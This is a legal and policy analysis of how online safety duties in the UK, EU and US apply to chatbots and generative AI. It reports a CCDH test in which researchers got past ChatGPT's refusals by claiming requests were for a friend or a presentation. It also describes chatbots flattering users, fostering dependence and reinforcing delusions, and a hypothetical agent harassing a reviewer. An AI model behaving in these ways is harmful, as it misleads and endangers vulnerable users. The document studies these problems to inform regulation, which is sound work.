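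The Hamburg approach and Ofcom's case against X can both be right, even though Ofcom's case is easier to bring if Grok's posts count as user-generated content. Under the Online Safety Act, content can count as user-generated because a user applied the tool that made it, even if the user is not its only author. A court could still hold the company responsible for the same post under defamation law.

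A ruling from the higher regional court in Hamm suggests that when one company builds a model and another puts it on a website, the second company is responsible for its output. According to Ground News' *Court*, a news summary, the judges decided that a business can be liable for misleading statements by its AI chatbot, and that responsibility lies with the operator, not the technology's supplier. In the Munich and Hamburg cases, the same company had supplied and operated the AI.

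### The American cases

The settlement of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* ended a case that could have produced the first major American ruling on a chatbot company's responsibility for a death. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used Character.AI, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, and let product liability claims over the app's design continue. The ruling did not decide whether Section 230 applied, because Character.AI had not relied on it in its motion to dismiss.

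In January 2026, the parties announced that they had agreed to settle "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). No jury considered whether the chatbot had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning about speech and products.

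Courts have ruled both for and against AI companies in defamation cases. In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings about errors and to the journalist's disbelief. The Munich court took a different view of what readers understand, but it was judging summaries that it said carried no sign of being unreliable.

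Conservative activist Robby Starbuck has got further with his defamation suit against Google. He says Google's chatbot Bard and other AI tools spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the case to continue, without establishing that Google defamed him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents and left the new questions for later.

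American public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its AI, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes this theory of actual malice as "sensational". The judge used the same word but would not rule the theory out before the parties had exchanged evidence. The chatbot's account seems a weak basis for the claim, because the model generates descriptions of its own design in the same way as the answers Starbuck says are false. Internal records showing that Google staff knew about the errors and left them in place would be much better evidence.

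Even if Section 230 covers chatbots, it may now save companies less time in court. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in litigation against social media companies that the section is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt criticises the ruling on its *section 230* page, arguing that the section was valuable mainly because it ended baseless cases at the earliest stage. The decision does not bind companies elsewhere in the country.

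A chatbot company can also defeat a lawsuit without relying on a safe harbour. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court agrees, it could dismiss the suit without deciding who counts as the author of ChatGPT's answers.

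## Which platform duties can govern how a model behaves?

Online safety laws require providers to act in advance, for example by assessing risks and checking ages. A court that holds a company liable for a chatbot's answer usually leaves the company to work out how to avoid another such answer. Legislators wrote most online safety duties with posts in mind, not as model-level obligations, which are duties about how a company trains or tests a model, or makes it behave. Some duties written for posts still work like model-level obligations in practice, because a chatbot company can hardly meet them without changing how its model answers, while others do not affect the model.

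A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to decline certain requests (refusal training). The company that runs the service can ban users, set the model's standing instructions, and filter inputs and outputs. Many filters are classifiers, programs that estimate whether a text or image belongs to a forbidden category. A business that licenses another company's model usually controls only the instructions, filters and bans, so it may be unable to meet a duty that depends on training.

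### Assessing risk before a change

The Online Safety Act requires a social network to reassess risk before making a significant change, a duty Ofcom is testing in the Grok case. If the network plans to let strangers message teenagers, for instance, it must first consider how groomers might use the feature.

The duty to assess significant changes before launch carries over well to generative AI. Adding photo editing to a chatbot is clearly a significant change. Replacing the model can be just as significant, even if the screen looks the same, because the new model may produce material that the old one refused to produce. In a good assessment, testers would try to obtain illegal material from the new model, using the same filters and instructions as the public version, and record the results. If the company then retrains the model or delays the launch, the duty has affected how the model behaves.

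The Act does not specify when a new version of a model counts as a significant change. Companies often adjust instructions and filters, and a full assessment for every edit would be excessive. But one new sentence in the instructions can alter millions of answers, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance.

Ofcom checks the quality of risk assessments, though its published cases mostly concern ordinary platforms. The law firm Reed Smith's running record, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, reports that in July 2026 Ofcom provisionally found an assessment by the provider of Im.ge inadequate. After Ofcom raised concerns about the file-sharing service Transfer.it, its provider redid the assessment and began checking files for known abuse images, and Ofcom took no further action. In an Ofcom survey of 125 services, 67% said they had completed an illegal content risk assessment, but the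 sample was not representative.

### Preventing people from encountering illegal content

User-to-user services must also take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering content that amounts to a priority offence. A social network might check uploads automatically or stop new accounts from livestreaming. Search services have a weaker duty to minimise the risk of people encountering such content.

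This duty can affect a model more directly than any other platform duty. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a leaflet to recruit members for a banned terrorist group. If the developer filtered such leaflets out of the training data, the model may write a less convincing one. Refusal training makes it likely to decline. An input filter might block the request, and if the user disguises the request well enough to get through, an output filter might still detect the leaflet. Companies often combine these measures because each sometimes fails.

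The Act leaves the choice of measures to the provider. A company could therefore filter the model's output without making the model itself less likely to write the leaflet. That may be enough while the company runs the model itself, but if it also publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

Account bans transfer easily from social media to generative AI. In November 2026, Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that Ofcom was recommending bans for users who "generate, share or upload" child sexual abuse content. The word "generate" suits image generators. But a ban stops one person from using the service without changing the model, so the next user can make the same request.

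### Matching known images

Social networks find many illegal images through hash matching. Ofcom explains that the technology turns a harmful image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and stores it in a database. Software then compares new uploads with the stored hashes. If h(x) is the hash of an uploaded image x, and D is the set of hashes in the database, the software flags the image when

d(h(x), k) ≤ t for at least one k in D,

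where d measures how much two hashes differ and t is the difference the service will tolerate. A higher t catches more cropped or recoloured copies, but it also flags more innocent pictures.

Hash matching works badly for generated images because a new illegal image has no entry in the database of known ones. The software will pass it unless it closely resembles an image already listed. Developers can still use hash matching to remove known abuse images from training data, and services can use it to check photographs that users upload for editing. Once somebody has found a generated image and added its hash to a database, other services can block copies of it.

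Since 30 September 2026, according to Reed Smith, Ofcom's codes have recommended hash matching, or something equally effective, against intimate images shared without consent. The recommendation covers large general search engines and some higher-risk user-to-user services. Ofcom's *Statement* on the measure cites the spread of generative AI tools as one reason this abuse is increasing. Ofcom recommends using a database such as StopNCII, to which people can submit hashes of their own intimate images. However, a person can submit a hash of a deepfake only if they know it exists and have a copy.

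The measure is already changing what services do. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services by late October. Several were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked UK users. Ofcom had also opened investigations into two adult services, an image host and a content-sharing site.

### Must a service look for new illegal content?

On 16 November 2026, the government laid one new Ofcom code and amendments to four existing ones before Parliament. The new code covers "proactive technologies" for user-to-user services, according to the culture department's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (DCMS, 2026). If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, gives February 2027 as the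 expected date.

The most important change for generative services concerns CSAM that is not in any database. Martin reports that large platforms will have to use tools that detect such images, but only in content that users share publicly. Other measures extend hash matching to known CSAM on pornography services and to terrorist material. Murray describes all of these as recommendations, although DCMS's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) says porn sites "must" use the technology. Under the Act, a provider may choose a different measure that meets the underlying duty.

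To check its output, an image generator needs a classifier that can recognise new abuse images. If the measure applies to X, it could cover pictures that Grok's account posts publicly. It would not cover unposted pictures from the private assistant, or anything from a standalone generator without sharing functions.

In June 2025, Ofcom had also proposed that some services consider automated tools for finding fraud and content promoting suicide and self-harm. It has now dropped the fraud measure, saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images, according to Martin. It plans to consult on other harms in spring 2027. Until then, its recommendation on detecting new material leaves out text, which is most of what a chatbot produces.

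Limiting detection to public content also makes less sense for a chatbot than for a messaging app. When software scans private messages between two people, it intrudes on a conversation that the provider was only carrying. A chatbot company's system already has to process every message to answer it, so checking the answer for abuse adds little intrusion. It would be more intrusive if staff read the conversation or the company reported the user.

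Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use accredited technology to find CSAM, including in private messages. The accuracy standards for that technology came into force only in September, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool has met them.

A dispute about how much the Act already requires lies behind the new codes. Damian Collins, a former MP who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November. According to the transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), which the witnesses have not had a chance to correct, Collins said Ofcom had told the Lords committee that platforms have no proactive obligation to scan for illegal content. He argued that this misread section 10, which contains the duty to prevent access, and that Parliament had expected companies to look for illegal material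 without waiting for complaints.

Two other witnesses thought Ofcom had been cautious. Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, said the Act allowed Ofcom to do more than it was prepared to do. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Act's duty of care, said Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act mentions by name, such as takedown systems and age checks.

Collins seems right that a duty to prevent access means little if a provider can wait for someone to report the content. But the Act requires only proportionate measures, and a tool that wrongly flags many lawful posts may not be proportionate. Ofcom already recommends automated detection for some kinds of content, so the practical disagreement is about whether providers must also use it for other kinds when no code recommends it.

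This dispute matters less for a chatbot, because its provider can prevent a lot of illegal content without scanning anything, by training the model to refuse requests for it. Such training is a design measure, which even Ofcom's reading, as Collins described it, does not exclude. But none of the measures in Murray's statement concerns how a company trains a model or what the model should refuse.

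SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025) contrasts the UK's preventive duties with the ban on general monitoring obligations in the EU's Digital Services Act. That ban concerns information that a provider transmits or stores for others. So requiring a company to check its own model's answers as the model produces them would arguably not conflict with the ban, but requiring it to search every stored conversation probably would.

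### Removing what people report

Removing a post from a social network deals with the source of the harm, but a chatbot can write a deleted answer again, as in the earlier diet example. The user who asked for the answer may also never report it.

A chatbot company could still use a report as evidence of a fault in the model. Staff could find the request that led to the answer, check whether small variations produce the same result, and adjust a filter or add examples to the refusal training. The Munich court's order against Google had a similar aim, since it covered future AI summaries as well as the one the publisher found. Ordinary takedown rules don't require this kind of repair, but the Online Safety Act's duties to assess and reduce risk might, though only if the same answer is likely to recur.

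### One image under two 48-hour rules

The UK and the United States have both set a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images shared without consent. In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added a similar duty to the Online Safety Act. The UK duty may not be in force yet, because parts of the 2026 Act have not yet started. Ofcom planned to consult by the end of the year on reflecting the duty in its codes.

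According to *Intimate images the UK’s planned takedown rule*, by the law firm ZwillGen, both rules cover digitally manipulated images as well as real ones. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to a social network's image generator and asks for a picture of her naked. The generator produces it on Monday morning. He posts it at nine on Tuesday, and she reports it at noon.

On Monday, neither 48-hour rule applies. In the UK, he has probably already committed a crime by creating the image, and the network's general duties might have led it to block the request. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish such an image or threaten to do so, but not simply to create one of an adult.

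The UK duty applies to intimate image content, which the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) defines as content that amounts to the offence of sharing an intimate image without consent. The duty therefore does not cover a picture that the man keeps to himself. The US process is also limited to images that someone has published on a platform.

When the picture appears on Tuesday, hash matching does not stop it because no database contains it yet. Its removal depends on the colleague's report. To make a valid report in the UK, she must declare that the content is an intimate image shared without consent and that she is the person shown or is acting for that person. She must also give her contact details and enough information for the network to find the image. The US Act requires much the same, plus a signature and a statement that she believes in good faith that she did not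 consent.

Both rules then give the network until noon on Thursday at the latest, but they treat doubtful reports differently. The UK duty does not apply if the provider considers that the picture is not intimate image content, or that the person reporting it is neither its subject nor acting for her. The US Act protects a platform that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. This makes removal the safer choice for the company and could encourage false reports about lawful pictures. The UK government can make regulations that add requirements for reports, partly to prevent misuse.

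On Wednesday, another user posts a cropped copy. In the wording published by Parallel Parliament, the UK duty covers content that the provider identifies as "the same, or substantially the same", so it should cover the copy if the network finds it. The US Act requires the network to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, and a cropped version may not count as identical. The UK duty also applies to search services, which must stop showing the image in their results. The US duty applies mainly to services that provide a forum for user-generated content, so it does not clearly cover a search engine.

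By Thursday the network has removed both versions. On Friday, the man uploads the same photograph and asks the generator for a new picture in a different pose. A UK provider could argue that the new picture is not substantially the same, and under the US rule it is not an identical copy. If he posts it, the colleague probably has to send a new report. Neither 48-hour rule requires the network to stop its generator from making pictures of her.

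The UK government wants to spare victims from having to report the same image more than once. Under the 2026 Act, ministers must designate a registry to give internet companies information about these images, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) adds that ministers may require companies to take down images on the register, with penalties of up to £3 million. A register could stop a reported image from spreading to other sites, but it would not cover a new image generated later.

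The colleague would have even fewer options if the man had used a separate app and sent her the file in a message to humiliate her. In the UK, an app with no search or sharing functions is not a regulated service for this purpose. The US Act does not normally cover such an app either, because it isn't a forum for user-generated content. The Act does cover services that regularly publish or host intimate images without consent, which might include a "nudification" site that displays its users' results.

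The two laws also cover different kinds of image. UK law can treat a picture of someone in only their underwear as intimate, while the US Act requires nudity or explicit sexual conduct. The US Act normally wouldn't cover a picture of the colleague in a bikini, like many of the Grok images, and UK law might not either.

The UK duty requires platforms to ensure that their "systems and processes" take down reported content in time, according to Hanson (2026) in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. One late removal would therefore not necessarily put a company in breach. A company that breaks the duty faces the Act's usual penalties, and ignoring Ofcom's final decision on intimate images can also be a crime. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against platforms that fail to comply reasonably with the removal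 process.

### Is a refusal a moderation decision?

The Online Safety Act requires services to accept complaints from users whose content they have removed as illegal, or whose accounts they have suspended for posting it. This duty, like the Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons for moderation decisions, also works well for chatbot account bans, since losing a chatbot account is much like losing a social media account.

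Both duties fit refusals less well. When a chatbot says it can't help, the model may have declined, an input filter may have blocked the prompt, or an output filter may have withheld the answer. The user often cannot tell which happened. Of the three, only blocking the prompt restricts something the user supplied, as with ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. The UK complaints duty also depends on the provider having acted against a user's content or account.

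All three could reasonably be treated as moderation. A chatbot that refuses to answer a teenager's questions about contraception withholds lawful information, and the teenager cannot tell whether the company intended this. But the refusal does not take down anything the teenager wrote, and other sources remain available. Issuing a formal decision for every refusal would also be a heavy burden, and a model's own account of why it refused may be wrong.

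A duty designed for models might require the company to let users flag refusals they think are mistaken and to look for patterns in what they flag. This would serve users better than individual appeals, because correcting a fault in the model could help everyone who asks similar questions.

### Terms that bind users but not the model

A service's terms set out what users may post and what happens if they break the rules. The Online Safety Act requires providers to explain in their terms how the service protects people from illegal content, and to apply those provisions consistently. The Digital Services Act requires intermediaries to explain their restrictions, including any automated moderation, and to enforce them fairly.

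Most chatbot companies could meet the basic duty by publishing a list of forbidden uses. That list governs what users do, but the model's behaviour depends on its training and on instructions that users normally cannot see. A company can ban requests for fraudulent letters in its terms and still run a model that writes such letters.

To make the duty work, a company would have to publish rules for the model itself, such as which requests it should refuse and how it should respond to a user in danger. It would also have to test whether the model follows them. Consistency is harder to achieve than on a social network, because a model can refuse a question and answer it a minute later. A regulator would probably have to judge how often the model follows the rules over many attempts, not whether it followed them in one conversation.

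### Feeds and age checks

Recommender rules govern the software that selects the posts people see. Ofcom's November codes would keep suspected illegal content out of children's feeds while the service assesses it. Martin lists terrorism, hate, suicide and self-harm among the subjects covered.

A chatbot without a feed has nothing comparable to rank. Rules on ranking content can still apply where a site recommends user-made characters or an app displays a gallery of generated pictures. They might keep a character that encourages self-harm off a child's home page, but they would not change how it replies to a child who finds it by name. Removing a topic from a model's answers is a job for refusal training or filters.

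Age checks transfer more easily to generative AI. Ofcom investigated Novi Ltd, which runs the AI companion site Joi.com, over whether it used highly effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* puts the site's estimated audience at nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. Novi introduced age checks during the investigation. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom closed the case in July 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken its duties.

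Joi.com could put an age check at the entrance because Ofcom's concern was children's access to pornography. A provider that wants to admit children to a general-purpose chatbot needs to link the result of the check to the model's behaviour, because the check alone does not make the model's answers safer. The provider might use stricter instructions for users under 18, or send their questions to a model with different refusal training.

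A service remains responsible for age checks even if another company performs them. In September 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Pornhub, which had begun to rely on age signals from Apple. Ofcom is asking whether the company that runs Pornhub did enough to establish that the method worked. A chatbot company that accepts an app store's information about a user's age could face the same question.

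### What can outsiders find out?

Transparency reports describe how a platform enforces its rules. In the UK, only services that Ofcom places in special categories must publish them, and Ofcom released the first register of these services in July 2026. The Digital Services Act requires more services to report, though its strictest reporting rules apply only to the largest platforms and search engines.

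The number of requests a model refuses is much harder to interpret than the number of posts a social network removes, which is some evidence of how the network moderates even though it does not show what moderators missed. A fall from one million refusals to half a million could mean that users made fewer dangerous requests, or that the model had started to comply with them. Useful reports would give the results of repeated tests, describe changes to the model and its filters, and show how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests.

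Researchers can put the same question to a chatbot hundreds of times and record the answers, but to see what a social network shows a particular teenager, they need that teenager's data or a test account. Ofcom planned to study chatbots from summer 2026 by examining how people sign up, how the chatbots respond to prompts and what safety features they have.

These tests can still miss what happens in the product people use. In Ofcom's research on generative AI and traditional search, 20.3% of searches for pornography returned links to sites that appeared to have neither age checks nor UK blocking. Ofcom ran the tests through developer interfaces, not consumer products, so the figure does not directly measure what children see. Tests with invented users also cannot show how a real person's conversations develop over several months. Researchers need access to private data to study that.

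### The duties compared

The verdicts concern how well each duty can govern a model once a law covers the service and the content.

| Duty | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before launch or major change | Well | The provider can test the model and repair it before the public uses it. |
| Preventing priority illegal content | Well | Refusal training and filters can stop an answer before anyone sees it. |
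| Matching known images | Badly | A newly made image has no fingerprint in the database, though matching helps with uploads and training data. |
| Detecting new CSAM | Partly | Classifiers can check generated images, but Ofcom's measure is limited to content that users share publicly. |
| Notice and takedown, including the 48-hour rules | Badly | The provider removes one output and the model can make another. |
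| Account bans | Partly | They stop a known offender but leave the model unchanged for everyone else. |
| Complaints and reasons for decisions | Partly | They fit suspended accounts, but a model's refusal does not remove a user's content. |
| Terms of service | Partly | They bind users, and the provider needs separate rules and tests for the model. |
| Recommender rules | Badly | They can govern lists of characters or pictures, but not what a model writes in a conversation. |
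| Age checks | Partly | They can keep children out of a sexual service, but a general chatbot must also change how it answers them. |
| Transparency reports | Partly | Counts of refusals reveal little without test results. |
| Researcher access | Partly | Researchers can question a model directly, but most real conversations are private. |

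## Which harms and which systems stay outside the rules?

The duties described so far apply only to regulated providers, and most of them concern particular pieces of content. But a long conversation can harm someone even if no message in it breaks a rule, and some AI systems can produce harmful messages for which no regulated company is responsible.

### When no single message is harmful

Under the Department for Education's standards for AI products in schools, developers should avoid phrases such as "You can trust me" and "No one else will understand", according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). A friend might say either of these things, so a moderator who looked at any one message would find nothing to remove. But a chatbot that repeats them every night to a lonely 14-year-old may gradually draw the teenager away from other people.

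Delusions can grow in a similar way. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are watching him. The chatbot replies sympathetically, suggests keeping a record and later helps him look for patterns in it. This might help someone who really is being watched, but it could strengthen a false belief in someone who is becoming ill. Ordinary advice can also become dangerous when combined. A teenager might ask how many calories an apple has, how to feel less hungry and how to turn down dinner politely. A magazine could print any one of the answers, but together they could help the teenager hide an eating disorder.

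Chatbots tend to agree with their users partly because people who rate answers for training often prefer agreeable ones, and training then makes such answers more likely. The model also processes the earlier conversation, so twenty sympathetic replies about a user's neighbours can make another one more probable. Samaritans warns that safeguards can weaken during long interactions. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", according to Futurism's *Bad Influence*.

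Online safety law mostly requires providers to act against named kinds of content, such as threats or material that encourages self-harm. A moderator or filter can check a single message against these categories. But harm that builds up over a conversation depends on the order and number of messages and on the person reading them. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* uses the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that develop through the interaction. Laws that define vulnerable groups in advance can miss an adult who was doing well when the conversations began.

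### The test with 13-year-old personas

Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, told the House of Lords that the Online Safety Act Network had opened a "ChatGPT-5" account as a 13-year-old. He said the chatbot gave advice about self-harm within two minutes and a list of pills for an overdose within 40, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. He was probably describing a test of an earlier model by CCDH, the group that also counted Grok's images. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports self-harm advice after two minutes, and Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of CCDH's full report, gives 40 minutes for the list of pills. The Network does not appear to have published a test of its own.

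CCDH's researchers created three accounts for imaginary American 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. Each account sent ChatGPT 20 prompts about its subject, in conversations of up to two hours. ChatGPT produced a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes. When it refused a request, they could easily get round the refusal by claiming that the answer was for a friend or a presentation.

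The researchers then ran each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's developer interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. Because CCDH chose the prompts, this figure does not measure how often real teenagers ask such things. The developer interface may also lack safeguards that the app has.

Most of this evidence concerns answers that are dangerous on their own. The children's duties in the Online Safety Act already include content that encourages suicide or eating disorders among the types of content they cover, so the test mainly supports improving filters and applying the Act to more chatbots. It provides much less evidence about dependence, because the child in the test was invented and could not become dependent.

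CCDH's figures on follow-up suggestions are more relevant to harm that builds up. In the original test, 47% of the harmful responses suggested ways to continue, some of which encouraged the user to go further into a harmful topic. In a later comparison, reported in CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU child safety website, GPT-5 offered follow-ups 99% of the time and the older model 9%. The harmful response rates were 53% for GPT-5 and 43% for the older model. The older model's figures differ from those in the original test, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

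### Ofcom's paper on AI companions

Ofcom's November 2026 discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy*, deals more directly with relationships between people and chatbots. According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, since a chatbot can appear attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance. It contributes to debate and places no new duties on companies.

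The survey that Ofcom published on the same day is a weak guide to how common dependence is. It found that 9% of child chatbot users, or about 7% of the surveyed children who use the internet, wanted company or someone to talk to. As a measure of attachment, this figure could be too high, because some of these children may simply enjoy a fictional conversation. It could also be too low, because other children may rely on a chatbot for personal advice without thinking of it as company.

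Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found a similar share in its survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, of whom 8% had used an AI companion. It also warned that the distinction between companions and homework assistants was becoming less clear. A rule that covers only apps sold as companions could therefore miss much of the behaviour it targets.

The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes growing evidence that emotionally expressive chatbots can increase loneliness and dependence. It notes that the traits that make them comforting, such as constant availability and perfect recall, also encourage people to depend on them. But lonely people may be more likely to seek a chatbot, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate cause from effect.

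Ofcom's own tests may help a little. In its *Transparency notice*, Ofcom says its researchers will test services including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie using accounts for fictional teenagers and adults. These tests can show whether a chatbot discourages a user from leaving or recommends human help, but not whether a real person becomes dependent on it.

### How far the existing duties reach

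The Online Safety Act comes closer to covering this harm for children than for adults. The children's duties cover the kinds of content the Act lists and any other kind that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children in the UK. Under the Act, content can also do harm through repetition. In their risk assessments, providers must consider features that affect how much children use a service, and the Act gives autoplay as an example. Ending every chatbot answer with an invitation to keep talking seems a close equivalent.

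But these provisions still depend on identifying a harmful kind of content. Ofcom would have to describe a kind that includes "No one else will understand" but excludes ordinary kindness. The duties also apply only to user-generated content on user-to-user services and search content on search services. On Ofcom's reading, they could cover the replies on a site for user-made characters, but not a standalone companion such as Replika. Colville told peers that 2% of children aged 9 to 17 had used Replika. The minister, Lord Hanson, said he would consider the comments.

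The Digital Services Act's systemic-risk duty covers serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing, and does not depend on a list of harmful content. Recital 83 mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. OpenAI may therefore have to assess whether ChatGPT makes some users dependent, even if every answer is lawful. A harm that affected only one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users would still affect about 1,600 people.

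This duty is broad in substance but covers very few chatbots. It will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, though perhaps only to its search function. The Commission has not designated any standalone companion app.

### Baroness Kidron's objection

When the Lords debated the power that became section 216A, Baroness Kidron objected that it dealt only with illegal harms. According to Parallel Parliament, she said it left out harms to children, coercive control and chatbots' willingness to help plan crimes. Her point about planning crimes is weaker against the final section, which also covers the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The rest of her objection still applies, because regulations under section 216A cannot deal with, for example, a lawful conversation that slowly isolates a child.

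Kidron's own amendments went further. According to Parallel Parliament's record, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said they would create strict offences for supplying chatbots that produce harmful material, outlaw coercive design and make senior technology executives personally liable. On 16 April, Kidron was still asking the Lords to insist on their chatbot amendments. The power Parliament passed at the end of April kept the government's narrower purposes.

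The minister replied that the power was a way to get the rules right through consultation, and that the House could reject any regulations. He asked Kidron for "breathing space". His reply partly answers her complaint about parliamentary oversight, but no consultation can extend section 216A to lawful harm. The government was dealing with wider risks to children separately. UTS (2026), an Australian university, notes that the consultation launched on 2 March explicitly considered issues unique to chatbots.

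That consultation led to the plans under section 214A for age limits, restrictions on sexual features and regular breaks. These measures can apply to lawful conversations, but they mainly control who may use a chatbot and for how long. A break may interrupt a harmful conversation without changing what the chatbot writes when the teenager returns. CMS reports that critics worry a ban aimed at sexual or romantic chatbots misses general companion apps that foster dependence. The plans don't cover adults. Australia's lower house took a more direct approach for children by voting to cover chatbots that encourage emotional dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

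Some critics think governments are already too willing to restrict chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many American bills copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. CMS reports that after Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, smaller developers set up services, often with weaker safeguards, to attract the teenagers who had left. This is a good reason not to rely on bans, but it also strengthens the case for design duties that apply to small companies.

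### Models on a user's own computer

Users can also run a companion without any online service. *Character Flaws*, by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, points out that people can retrain open models such as Meta's Llama without the developer's oversight. Someone could train one to play a character that encourages self-harm and run it on a home computer.

The developer could test the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it. But neither law's content duties apply when a company publishes its own model weights on its own website. A site where other people upload retrained versions is regulated, but its operator cannot recall copies already downloaded, and the file itself may be lawful. Australia, however, does place duties on model-sharing sites.

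The user has the most control over what the model writes but is not providing an internet service, so regulations under section 216A could not cover this use either. The criminal law still applies, for example if the user makes CSAM, but police may have no way to know. Routine checks on private computers would be far more intrusive than checks on a company's chatbot. Placing a duty on developers before they release a model is more practical, though a determined user can often undo refusal training.

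### Companies that build on another company's model

A harmful chatbot character may involve several companies. CyberScoop reports that Graphika found at least 10,000 chatbots advertised as sexualised characters who appeared to be children. Some of them used models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through developer interfaces. The report does not give a count for each company.

Under the Online Safety Act, the provider of a user-to-user service is the entity that controls who can use it. If a chatbot is on a regulated character site, the duties fall on the company that runs the site. That makes sense for age checks and for removing characters, but the company usually cannot retrain a model it licenses. The model's supplier can retrain it, but has no duty under the Act for what the site shows its users. The supplier's contract may allow it to suspend the site for breaking its terms. If the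 chatbot is instead on a standalone companion app, the Act may not impose duties on either company.

The EU's systemic-risk duty applies only to services with at least 45 million users. A model could reach 60 million people through a hundred small apps without the duty applying to any of them, even if a fault in the model affected them all.

Ministers could use section 216A to regulate some model suppliers, because a model that a company offers to businesses over the internet arguably meets the definition of an AI service. The regulations would need to divide the work between the supplier and the app's operator, perhaps by requiring the supplier to test the model and the operator to check ages and monitor use.

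### Agents that post for a user

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, such as browsing websites, sending messages or posting on social media. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to deal with a customer's bad review. The agent finds the customer on a social network, opens several accounts and posts dozens of replies that name the customer's employer.

Winston Taylor reads the Online Safety Act as treating the replies as user-generated content, because the owner applied the tool. On that reading, the network must deal with them as it would with any other harassment. But the state of mind that counts is presumably the owner's, and the owner may never have read the replies.

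The company that supplies the agent is best placed to train it not to harass people, but the Act gives it no duty over what the agent posts elsewhere. If the agent searches the web, the company probably runs a search service, but its duties would then cover the results the agent shows the owner, not the replies about the customer. If the agent sent the messages by email instead, there might be no regulated service, because the Act exempts services that let users exchange only emails.

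Section 216A could fill part of this gap because it lets ministers regulate AI services that people use to commit or facilitate priority offences, which include harassment. The section would be harder to apply if the owner did not intend any harassment and nobody had committed the offence.

### Choices and accidents

The table gives the most likely explanation for each gap in UK law.

| Gap | Choice or accident? | Reason |
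|---|---|---|
| Lawful conversations that harm adults | Choice | In November 2022, ministers dropped planned duties on lawful content that is harmful to adults, largely over free speech concerns. |
| Lawful conversations that harm children over time | Accident in 2023, partly a choice in 2026 | Legislators wrote the children's duties around content. Ministers later knew of the problem but kept section 216A to illegal content and offences. |
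| Standalone chatbots | Both | Ministers deliberately excluded tools that providers control, but do not seem to have foreseen how much this would leave out. |
| Models that people run offline | Side effect of a choice | Parliament chose to regulate internet services, so private use falls outside the Act. |
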